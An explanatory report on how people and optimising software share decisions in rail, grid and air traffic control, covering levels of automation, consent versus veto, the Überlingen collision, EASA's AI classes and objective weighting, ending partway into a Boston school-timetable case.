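# Human-machine decision-making in complex optimisation systems: authority, trust and the limits of joint control

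## What it means for people and optimising machines to decide together

In human-machine decision-making, people and software share the work of making a choice. It occurs in railways, power grids, air traffic control, warehouses and public planning, wherever there are more possible plans than a person could compare. The software is often an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. The *operator* is the person who supervises, approves, changes or carries out what the software proposes. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, deals mainly with the optimiser. Human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, deals with how the operator and the equipment work together.

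### Three trains and one detour

Suppose a railway line closes at 8:00 with three trains waiting at the junction before the closed section. The only way round is a single-track detour that holds one train at a time. An express with 200 passengers needs 10 minutes to cross it, a stopping train with 400 passengers needs 15, and a freight train needs 30. The dispatcher has to decide the order in which they cross.

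The order is the *decision variable*, which is what the decision-maker is free to choose. To rank the six possible orders, the dispatcher needs an *objective*, the quantity to maximise or minimise. Sensible objectives here include the minutes that trains spend waiting and the minutes that passengers spend waiting.

| Order | Express waits | Stopping train waits | Freight waits | Train-minutes | Passenger-minutes |
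|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express, stopping, freight | 0 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 4,000 |
| Stopping, express, freight | 15 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 3,000 |
| Express, freight, stopping | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 16,000 |
| Stopping, freight, express | 45 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Freight, express, stopping | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 22,000 |
| Freight, stopping, express | 45 | 30 | 0 | 75 | 21,000 |

Which train should go first depends on whether the objective is to minimise train delay or passenger delay. Sending the express first holds the stopping train and its 400 passengers for 10 minutes, while sending the stopping train first holds the express and its 200 passengers for 15. The express should therefore go first to minimise train delay, but the stopping train should go first to minimise total passenger delay, which would be 3,000 passenger-minutes instead of 4,000.

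Now add that the freight driver will exceed the legal working hours unless the train enters the detour by 8:20. This is a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, and it rules out the top two rows. The best remaining order for passengers is stopping train, freight, express, at three times the earlier cost. In symbols, the optimiser's task is to

minimise Σ nᵢ · wᵢ(x) over all orders x, subject to w_freight(x) ≤ 20,

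where nᵢ is the number of passengers on train i and wᵢ(x) is its wait in minutes under order x.

A constraint differs from a heavy penalty because no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it. The wording of real requirements reflects this distinction. MUAC's *ARGOS*, a presentation from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre about its planned air traffic system, says traffic "must be" free of conflicts, with 5 nautical miles between aircraft now and 8 between their predicted positions eight minutes ahead. The wider figure presumably allows for prediction errors. By contrast, the system should "try" to provide a direct route.

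### The decision cycle and where people enter it

Searching is one step in a longer *decision cycle*. A model turns data about the state of the system into decision variables, an objective and constraints. The optimiser searches, and its best plan goes to the operator as a recommendation. The operator accepts, changes or rejects it, staff and equipment carry out the choice, and feedback on the result becomes data for the next round.

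Errors can enter at any step. The passenger count for the stopping train may be last month's average. The model may treat crossing times as fixed when wet rails lengthen them. With only six orders to compare, the search can check every one, so the plan it returns is the best under the model. On larger problems, the software often returns the best plan it has found so far, and a better one may exist.

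A large working example is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. In November the agency announced its extension to all 22 centres that handle en route traffic. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the system predicts congestion from about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. The "human choice" shown as a single step in the scheme above therefore involves people in at least three places.

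According to the FAA's own figures, SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Nobody can observe the same flight on its old route, so any saving is measured against an estimate, which makes feedback the difficult step of the cycle.

People can enter the cycle at three points: setting the problem, judging the plan and taking over.

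Setting the problem means choosing the data, the objective and the constraints before the search begins. The dispatcher at the junction can change the objective by counting passengers instead of trains. Finding a relief driver for the freight train removes a constraint, the 8:20 limit, and saves 6,000 passenger-minutes. In some designs, people do little besides setting the problem. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a highly automated form of train rescheduling that railway companies are exploring (*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*). The software would detect a problem, decide and act, while supervisors would review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority and how much delay is tolerable.

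Once the optimiser has finished its search, the dispatcher judges the plan. Suppose the recommended order holds the express for 45 minutes, and the dispatcher knows that many of its passengers have a ferry to catch. Sending the express first and the freight second gets them to the ferry and respects the driver's hours, but raises the total from 9,000 to 16,000 passenger-minutes. This is an *override*, a human decision that replaces or changes the machine's recommendation. It is a mistake by the optimiser's score, but it may still be the right decision because the objective leaves out the ferry. The dispatcher can also do more than accept or reject a plan. Mussi and colleagues also describe a joint mode in which operator and software take turns proposing alternatives and checking them.

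A person has to take over when the plan stops working. If the freight train breaks down on the detour at 8:25, none of the six orders is any use, and the dispatcher has to hold trains and find buses by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with this kind of task while removing the practice they need for it.

The right point of entry depends partly on how well the problem can be defined beforehand. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal by Saenz and colleagues for two arrangements. When the process is fairly closed, with known inputs, and the risks are severe, the machine does the task and the human monitors it. When the process is open and the risk is low, the two interact and learn from each other. A major disturbance on a power grid combines an open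 process with severe risk, so neither arrangement fits it.

### What makes the real cases complex

Three trains can run in six different orders, which fit in a small table. Ten trains can run in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check all the orders for twenty trains. Optimisers avoid checking every order by ruling out large groups of plans at once, or by improving good candidates step by step. An operator who receives the chosen plan has no practical way to compare it with all the alternatives.

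Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of German and Swiss railways, French and Dutch grid operators and Portugal's air navigation service, drew up their account of these decisions in a workshop with such companies. The account relies on practitioners' descriptions rather than measurements, but they found much the same difficulties in all three industries. Grid engineers, for instance, can change how lines connect, move generation between plants, limit consumption or draw on batteries. They can combine these choices, some of which are on-or-off and others matters of degree.

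The parts of such a system also affect one another. On a dense rail network, holding one train can delay others far away and much later. A power grid has to stay within its limits with all equipment working and, typically, after the loss of any single element. For a grid of 1,000 elements, this adds 1,000 cases to check for every candidate plan, and checking every pair of failures would add almost 500,000 more.

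Uncertainty makes this harder. Material shortages delay repairs, storms close airspace, and controllers fall ill. A supervisor may know hours ahead that the military will activate a block of airspace and can plan for it, but unforeseen disruptions leave only minutes to respond.

Grid operators measure time pressure by the *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the lead time of the action. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20, and a switching operation needs 12 minutes to take effect, the last time to decide is 14:08. Every step in the decision cycle up to and including the human choice has to happen by then. A longer search may find a better plan, but it leaves the operator less time to judge it.

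Some of the aims in a joint decision conflict openly. Allowing more aircraft into a sector increases capacity but also the load on the controller, and rerouting flights at short notice makes traffic less predictable for everyone downstream. Weights in the objective can represent these conflicts, but aims left out of the model are harder to deal with. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, an experimental optimiser that adjusts the waypoints and flight levels of simulated aircraft. Falcon met its constraints on the conditions in which each aircraft must leave the sector, and its routes were efficient. However, they departed from the orderly, repeatable technique that instructors teach, apparently because nothing in the formulation rewarded order.

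### Authority, trust and reliance

In *supervisory control*, a machine acts while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. The highly automated rail rescheduling described above would be an example. SMART is a *decision aid*, a system that gives an operator information, a ranking or a recommended action. It is not supervisory control, because nothing happens until people act on its recommendations.

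*Authority* is the power to make a decision take effect. Within an organisation, one person can have that power while others have the ability to make the decision well or the duty to answer for it. Under SMART, facility managers have authority over a scheduling recommendation, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers may then have to answer for the safety of traffic that a manager's decision has shaped. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that 25 US lawmakers asked in October 2026 whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation once their managers have accepted it. The FAA's statement that local leaders may accept or decline a recommendation does not answer that question.

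*Trust* is the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve the operator's goals in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output, whatever the attitude. The two often occur together, and writers often merge them, as when Mussi and colleagues define overtrust as human reliance that exceeds the reliability of the AI. But either can occur without the other. A dispatcher with two minutes left may accept a plan she doubts, and a dispatcher who thinks highly of the software may still work through every plan by hand because company rules require it. The distinction affects which remedy is suitable. Better explanations might change the first dispatcher's opinion of the software, but her immediate problem is lack of time.

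The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) illustrates trust, reliance and authority with an imagined case. Cameras with image-recognition software watch the perimeter of a group of buildings and alert the guards to anything suspicious. The guards come to trust the software to notice every intrusion, and they rely on it by no longer watching the screens. They also find that it mistakes dogs for people. So they trust it to detect an intruder but not to identify one, and they restrict its authority to non-destructive actions, such as turning on lights. Their trust applies to particular functions, and a single judgment of the whole machine would be too coarse to guide them.

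### How much the machine decides today

Industries differ in how much of the decision cycle they have automated, which researchers grade on scales of *levels of automation*. Air traffic control has automated less than an outsider might guess. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for the British air traffic control company NATS, wrote in January 2026 that controllers have tools to identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but that these tools suggest no action and no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* similarly describes the current aids at the Maastricht centre as only detecting conflicts.

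SMART does not contradict this. The FAA's prelaunch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, presents the system as a planning layer for use before flights depart. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART lets staff consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance. The NATS researchers were writing about instructions to aircraft already in a controller's sector, where there is much less time to think.

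Much of the work on other networks is also still manual. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers explore solutions themselves and verify them in simulation, with few automated assistants. Airspace supervisors decide on their own when to split a sector in two or merge it with its neighbour, using information scattered across several platforms.

The Maastricht centre plans to go much further with ARGOS, which is not yet in operation. Carvell and colleagues call it the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. The centre aims to automate separation fully in basic traffic situations, and to provide automated decision-making and support for carrying out decisions in complex ones. The degree of automation within a single control room would then vary with the difficulty of the traffic, and controllers would take part only in the hard cases.

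## Who decides: ways of dividing authority

The Maastricht plan would leave easy traffic to software and bring controllers in for the hard cases. Researchers have proposed general schemes for dividing work between people and machines since 1951. The earliest scheme assigns whole tasks to a person or a machine. Later ones assign the right to approve or stop an action, and can assign it differently at each step of a decision.

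### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It contains 11 statements about what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better than people. The table shortens the version that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

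| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Keeping a large store of knowledge and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
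| Judgment | |

Designers can use the list to assign each task to whichever side does it better. For the three trains at the junction, the software would calculate the delay under each possible order, and the dispatcher would decide how much a missed ferry matters.

The method fails for several reasons. Its entries go out of date, and people no longer have such a clear advantage in recognising patterns and storing large amounts of information. Fitts's group expected this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Some tasks suit people and machines equally well, and others suit neither. The list also leaves out cost, training, fatigue and the quality of the job left to people after automation. That job is often to watch for rare failures, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among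 the things controllers do badly.

Because the list compares abilities, it also provides no way to settle a joint decision when the dispatcher and the software each do their part and then disagree about which train goes first.

de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. In their view it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when the machine does it better. They add that such a theory should explain allocations that designers have already made, and that its purpose is not to guide engineering decisions. Their defence therefore gives up the use of the list as a design method, although they cite a 1997 review that found it was still the technique practitioners used most.

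### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank addressed authority directly in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their scale takes a single function and assigns the right to propose, approve, stop and know about an action. The National Research Council used this version:

| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts |
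| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | It narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | It suggests one option |
| 5 | It carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | It acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | It acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person |
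| 10 | It decides and acts without regard to the person |

From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. The council cautioned that the levels are qualitative, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4.

A single number also leaves out much of what a system does. Software that only warns a controller of a conflict sits at level 1 because it suggests no solution. Yet it has taken over projecting flight paths through space and time, another task the council listed as a human weakness.

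### Four stages, graded separately

The council's remedy was to grade information and decisions on separate scales, and to record separately whether a person or a machine carries out the action. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens developed the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their model splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill. The designer then checks how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the four levels until they pass these checks.

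Suppose two airliners are flying at 36,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 64 nautical miles from the crossing point and covers 8 miles a minute. The other is 60 miles away and covers 7.5 miles a minute. Both will reach the crossing in 8 minutes.

| Stage | The task in this conflict | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Find each aircraft's position, height and speed | Pilots report by radio | Radar and transponders supply the data, and the display dims other traffic |
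| Analysing | See that both will arrive together | The controller projects the tracks mentally | Software calculates when and how closely they will pass |
| Choosing | Decide which aircraft moves, and how | The controller works out a solution | Software selects a 1,000-foot descent for the second aircraft |
| Acting | Get the instruction to the pilot | The controller speaks it | Software sends it by data link |

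Most control rooms today combine high automation in the first two rows with low automation in the last two. To go further, a designer could automate the sending of instructions and leave the choice to the controller, or do the reverse.

The National Research Council proposed an upper limit on automation that falls as risk rises. Software can safely decide to pass an aircraft to the next controller because the consequences are predictable. Instructions to an aircraft are less predictable, and so riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them wrongly.

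The stages are less separate than they appear in the table. If the display has dimmed a third aircraft at 35,000 feet as irrelevant, the controller may choose the 1,000-foot descent without noticing that aircraft. The software has then influenced her decision, even though she has full authority over it.

### Consent and veto

At level 5, *consent*, the machine waits for approval, while at level 6, *veto*, it acts unless someone stops it. An operator with time to study every recommendation can produce the same result under either rule. If she is too busy to respond, the machine carries out the recommendation only under veto.

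In the grid example of the previous section, the deadline for a decision was 14:08. Suppose the software recommends a switching operation at 14:05, while the operator is on the telephone about another fault. Under consent, the operation does not go ahead, and the overloaded line disconnects automatically at 14:20. Under veto, with a two-minute window, the operation goes ahead at 14:07. The switching saves the line if the recommendation is right, but may overload another line if it is wrong.

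A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let r be the chance that the operator reviews the recommendation in time, and q the chance that it is right. Let D be the cost of failing to carry out a right recommendation, and H the cost of carrying out a wrong one. If a review always catches an error, the expected losses are

consent: (1 − r) · q · D

veto: (1 − r) · (1 − q) · H

Veto is therefore better when H/D is less than q/(1 − q). For a machine that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19, so veto is better unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. The operator's workload determines r, which does not affect the threshold. A heavier workload makes the choice of rule matter more, but it does not change which rule is better.

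That result holds only if recommendations are as good in busy periods as in quiet ones, which is doubtful. A storm that overwhelms the operator with alarms may also produce conditions that the software's model does not cover. The threshold depends on the software's accuracy when nobody is checking, so if that accuracy falls to 70%, the threshold drops from 19 to about 2.3.

The assumption that reviews catch every error is also optimistic. Forty requests an hour at 30 seconds each would take up 20 minutes, and an operator under that load may start approving at a glance, so that consent works like automatic execution with a delay. Veto interrupts her less, but she can stop only what she notices. The council's rule about risk suggests using both: consent for actions whose errors would be serious, and veto for those that are easy to reverse.

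### Allocation that shifts

All these schemes can be fixed in advance, but a person or a machine can do many tasks acceptably, and the better choice may change during a shift. In *adaptive allocation*, the system moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Some designs, which researchers often call *adaptable*, let the operator decide when to move a task.

An adaptive system needs a trigger for shifting authority between human and machine. The trigger can be an event, such as an aircraft heading for the ground with no reaction from the pilot. It can also be a measurement of the operator, such as slow responses or a change in heart rate, or a model's estimate of workload. Alternatively, an algorithm can assign each case to the human or the machine based on their predicted accuracy, as discussed later under joint performance.

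Events are the easiest triggers to specify, but they don't indicate whether the operator needs help. Measurements of the operator may register overload only after it has begun. Workload models are meant to predict overload before it begins, but they require elaborate calculation. De Winter and Dodou describe one from 2008 that spaced out messages to car drivers according to their age, their speed and the curvature of the road. They doubt that such precise estimates hold outside a laboratory, because many other factors affect drivers there.

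A trigger can also fire too often. If software takes over a task whenever a controller has 12 aircraft and returns it at 11, the task may switch between them every minute. Returning it at 8 instead would prevent that.

The handover creates two risks. Suppose the software has been keeping two aircraft apart and returns the task to the controller because its confidence has dropped. If the software stops work when the message appears, and the controller reads the message 20 seconds later, nobody is keeping the aircraft apart in the meantime. If the software continues until she presses a key, and she starts giving instructions before pressing it, the aircraft may receive different instructions from her and the software.

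Guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024 addresses the second risk with a rule that each task belongs to either the person or the system at any one time, though it may pass between them. In the agency's example, software manages an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot manages its attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. However, lowering the nose also makes the aircraft accelerate, so the pilot's task affects the software's, and the two still need to communicate.

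### Überlingen: two instructions and no settled order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that operates independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

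BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev crew is already starting down |
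| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent to Zurich, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after TCAS first instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, one of the pilots pointed out the instruction. The instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command of the flight, replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international and national rules, and the procedures of operators and the TCAS manufacturer, were incomplete and partly contradictory.

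David Learmount reported in *Flight International* that individual pilots from two British airlines, a Danish carrier and the Royal Air Force, among others, said they would probably have followed the controller too, although they knew that their own procedures required the opposite. Russian authorities confirmed that in their practice the controller came first. The pilots were only those a journalist had approached, so their answers do not show how common the view was, but they make it hard to attribute the decision to one crew's poor judgment.

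Giving precedence to either TCAS or the controller would probably have prevented this collision, in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes a passage from the bureau's report stating that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had acted only on the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, which had descended 1,110 feet by the moment of impact, would have passed below it.

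Of the two rules, following TCAS is the better one because TCAS coordinates both aircraft directly. The controller had told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

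Precedence settled which instruction a crew should obey, but the controller still did not automatically receive TCAS instructions, so he could not know that his second instruction contradicted the one from TCAS. In 2004 the bureau also recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' equipment.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Precedence was one of several failures that night, and many of the others involved people who could have helped but had no power to act. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. He had no authority over the aircraft, which were Zurich's responsibility, so he tried to telephone the controller there. He couldn't get through because technicians had switched off Zurich's main telephone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

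In the Tupolev, the pilot who twice pointed out the climb instruction had no official function on the flight. The BFU notes that nobody took up his objection.

The Zurich controller, by contrast, had authority over the aircraft and the duty to keep them apart, but without knowing it, he had lost some of his ability to do so. He was working alone at two workstations with different radio frequencies because a colleague was resting, as was usual on quiet nights. The maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his screens, and he received no notice of this. The bureau calculated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

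These mismatches call for different remedies. Someone with ability but no authority needs a reliable way to reach the person in charge, or permission to act in an emergency. Someone with authority but too little ability needs information and time, or should give the decision to someone else. The Zurich controller already had full authority, so more would not have helped.

A person can also remain responsible for decisions after losing the authority to make them. Suppose a rail company lets software choose the order of trains at a junction but holds the dispatcher answerable for delays. If she may intervene only after an alert, she will answer for choices she had no chance to make. The legal duties of oversight discussed later in the report have the same problem, because naming a responsible person does not give that person control.

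### The objection that levels describe machines

Critics of levels and lists, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, argue that both rest on what human factors researchers call the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest unchanged. A conflict alert, for instance, relieves the controller of looking for conflicts but also changes her job in ways that the system's level does not show. She now has to judge whether each alert is genuine and remember which conflicts the software cannot detect. She may also plan more boldly because she expects a warning.

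Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should ask how to make automation a good "team player" rather than who does what. Two control rooms could both work at level 5 and still differ greatly. In one, the software might show its assumptions and let the dispatcher test alternatives, while in the other it might show only a plan and an "approve" button.

Defenders reply that the alternative is too vague to build from. De Winter and Dodou accept that theories of teamwork identify matters a designer should consider, but they object that these theories do not specify whether to automate a given function and are hard to test because they make few definite predictions. Another defender, Gavan Lintern, argued that researchers who abandon the allocation of functions cannot expect engineers to take them seriously.

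The objection is strong against using levels to predict how well people and machines will perform together, but weaker against using them to specify permissions. Someone still has to decide, before a system goes into service, whether it may send an instruction without approval, and the Überlingen collision showed what can happen when nobody does. The 2000 model partly answers the critics, because it makes the effect on the operator the first test of any proposed level.

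### The European regulator's classes

EASA builds its classes of AI on the four stages of the 2000 model. Its 2024 guidance defines authority as the ability to decide without needing the other member's approval. EASA assigns a system to one of six classes based on the main task that the person and system perform together and everything the system can do. The class helps determine how much safety evidence the developer must produce.

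| Class | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Predicting or organising data on a display |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Configuring an aircraft for its approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot |
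| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with intervention after an alert | Limited | Flying a fleet of drones that one person oversees |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | |

The agency calls both forms of class 2 *human-AI teaming*. In 2A, the division of tasks follows a pattern set in advance, and the system helps the person reach her own goal. In 2B, the person and the system share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they work, which is adaptive allocation.

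A system is permanently classed by the highest level of automation it offers. The class is therefore useful for approval but a poor guide to what the system is doing at any given moment, since a virtual co-pilot may spend most of a flight only giving advice. The classes also blur the difference between consent and veto. Class 2A includes both a system that acts after the pilot has decided and one that decides to continue a landing unless the pilot overrides it.

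In this scheme, the person in class 2B has only partial authority but remains accountable for the whole operation. The agency argues that this is justified because she can intervene in every action, but that helps only if she has time to notice a bad one. It accepts that class 3 will require new thinking about accountability.

The 2024 classes apply only to systems that contain machine learning, so they exclude an optimiser that works from equations alone, even if it has the same power to act.

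These classes are still guidance, and the binding rules are in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 it released a new draft of the guidance for comment, which adds class 3, in which the person may be remote or absent, and covers further techniques, including AI based on explicit logic (EASA, 2026). According to a summary in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also allow "delegated oversight", in which a separate system monitors in place of a person. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role must be workable, with training and the means to override and recover.

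### AI4REALNET's three arrangements

The European research project AI4REALNET has a single scheme for power grids, railways and air traffic, set out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). The scheme selects one of three arrangements based on the situation, its demands, and the capabilities of the human and the machine.

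With *AI-assisted full human control*, software gathers and combines information, and may recommend decisions, but people carry out every action. In *joint human-AI decision-making*, people and software can each observe, decide and act on their own, so they must keep each other informed about who is doing what. Each can also learn from the other's choices. Under *full AI-based control*, software runs simple functions by itself, and the operator combines them to do a larger task.

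The joint arrangement carries the greatest risk of doubled authority, because two parties can act on the same network at once. The framework's safeguard is two-way communication. The Überlingen mid-air collision suggests adding a rule for which party takes precedence, since messages can arrive late or go unheard. Full AI-based control has a different weakness. After a fault, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation and give the operator the most detailed control over its parts, but she may have lost the skill to use it.

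GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a grid control room, uses the most cautious arrangement. It checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several different plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. This is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced arrangement with it.

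The project has been preparing to test its ideas in simulators for all three industries. By September 2025 it had defined 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site.

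## Telling an optimiser what is wanted

GridOptions gives grid operators several plans to choose from. They can choose only among plans that the search has produced, and the search follows the objective and constraints that someone wrote beforehand. People steer an optimiser by weighting objectives, adding constraints, fixing parts of a plan or picking from finished alternatives. In *interactive optimisation*, they revise the problem after seeing each result.

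### Weights and trade-off curves

The simplest way to combine several objectives is to multiply each by a weight and add them up:

minimise a₁·f₁(x) + a₂·f₂(x) + … + aₖ·fₖ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) measures how badly plan x does on objective i, and aᵢ is the weight on that objective. The passenger-minutes at the railway junction were a sum of this kind, with each train's wait weighted by its number of passengers.

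School start times show how sensitive the result can be. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a reduced version of a problem that San Francisco's school district faced. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. The district needs more buses if too many students start at the same time, and families have to rearrange their days if schools move far from their current start times.

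Let L be the number of students in the busiest slot, in hundreds, and D the average change in start time, in minutes. The optimiser minimises a·L + D. The weight a is the extra average change, in minutes, that the district would accept to take 100 students out of the busiest slot. The study's enrolments and current start times give these scores for four of the schedules:

| Schedule | Average change | Students in busiest slot | Score at a = 1.35 | Score at a = 1.40 |
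|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 min | 2,565 | 43.13 | 44.41 |
| B | 11.5 min | 2,453 | 44.62 | 45.84 |
| C | 14.5 min | 2,322 | 45.85 | 47.01 |
| D | 16.5 min | 1,987 | 43.32 | 44.32 |

The optimiser returns schedule A at a weight of 1.35 and schedule D at 1.40. This increase of less than 4% changes the start time at three schools, which have 3,543 of the 5,857 students. Few people could say whether 100 students are worth 1.35 minutes or 1.40.

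All four schedules are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other schedule does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Plotting such schedules produces a *trade-off curve*, which shows how much worse one objective gets as the other improves. Going from B to C adds three minutes to the average change and takes only 131 students out of the busiest slot, while going from C to D adds another two minutes and takes out 335.

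The curve also shows a weakness of weights. Schedules B and C are reasonable compromises, but the optimiser will never choose them, because either A or D scores better at every value of a. On a graph, B and C lie above the straight line from A to D, and a weighted sum can't select points there.

The district can get B by using a constraint, limiting the busiest slot to 2,500 students while minimising the average change. Limits are often easier to state than weights, since a transport manager may know how many students the buses can carry. But a limit can be impossible to meet. For example, no schedule keeps the busiest slot below 1,900 students, because an even split puts about 1,952 in each slot.

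Fixing part of a plan shows how much a local request worsens the plan as a whole. If the principal of Everett Middle School insists on 9:30, the smallest possible average change across the ten schools rises from 8.5 to 16.5 minutes.

### Guiding the search

People can also direct the search while it runs. This can help when a problem is too large for the computer to check every plan, because the algorithm may spend its time on the wrong part of the problem. In *human-guided search*, a person looks at the current plan on a screen, chooses which part the algorithm should try to improve, and goes back to an earlier plan if the result is disappointing.

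Klau, Lesh and colleagues developed a version of this in *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (2002). Users mark each element of the plan as having high, medium or low mobility. Every change the algorithm makes must involve a high-mobility element and must not alter a low-mobility one. Someone planning deliveries could assign high mobility to the customers in a suburb where two vans cross paths, and low mobility to those in the rest of the city. The algorithm is a *tabu search*, which temporarily forbids undoing recent changes so that it doesn't keep returning to the same plan.

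The group ran user studies on four problems: delivery routes, factory schedules, diagrams with few crossing lines, and a simplified form of protein folding. Guided tabu search did much better than the group's earlier system, in which people guided a simpler, exhaustive search. In a 2010 survey of the project, the group concluded that human guidance can improve even powerful search algorithms. But the objective in these experiments was fixed in advance, so they tested whether people can help a computer find a high-scoring plan, which is a different skill from deciding what the score should measure.

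Other methods use human judgment to decide which plans the search develops further. According to CORDIS, the AI4REALNET project has worked on one of these, interactive evolutionary optimisation, for dividing airspace into sectors.

### Boston's withdrawn timetable

Boston's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's 2017 competition for algorithms to plan its bus routes and start times. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the second half of an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes what happened next.

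The district wanted later starts for teenagers, earlier dismissal for young children, a fairer distribution of good start times, suitable arrangements for students with special needs, and lower costs. Administrators had also considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but told the school committee that other goals had taken priority, according to the first half of Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review.

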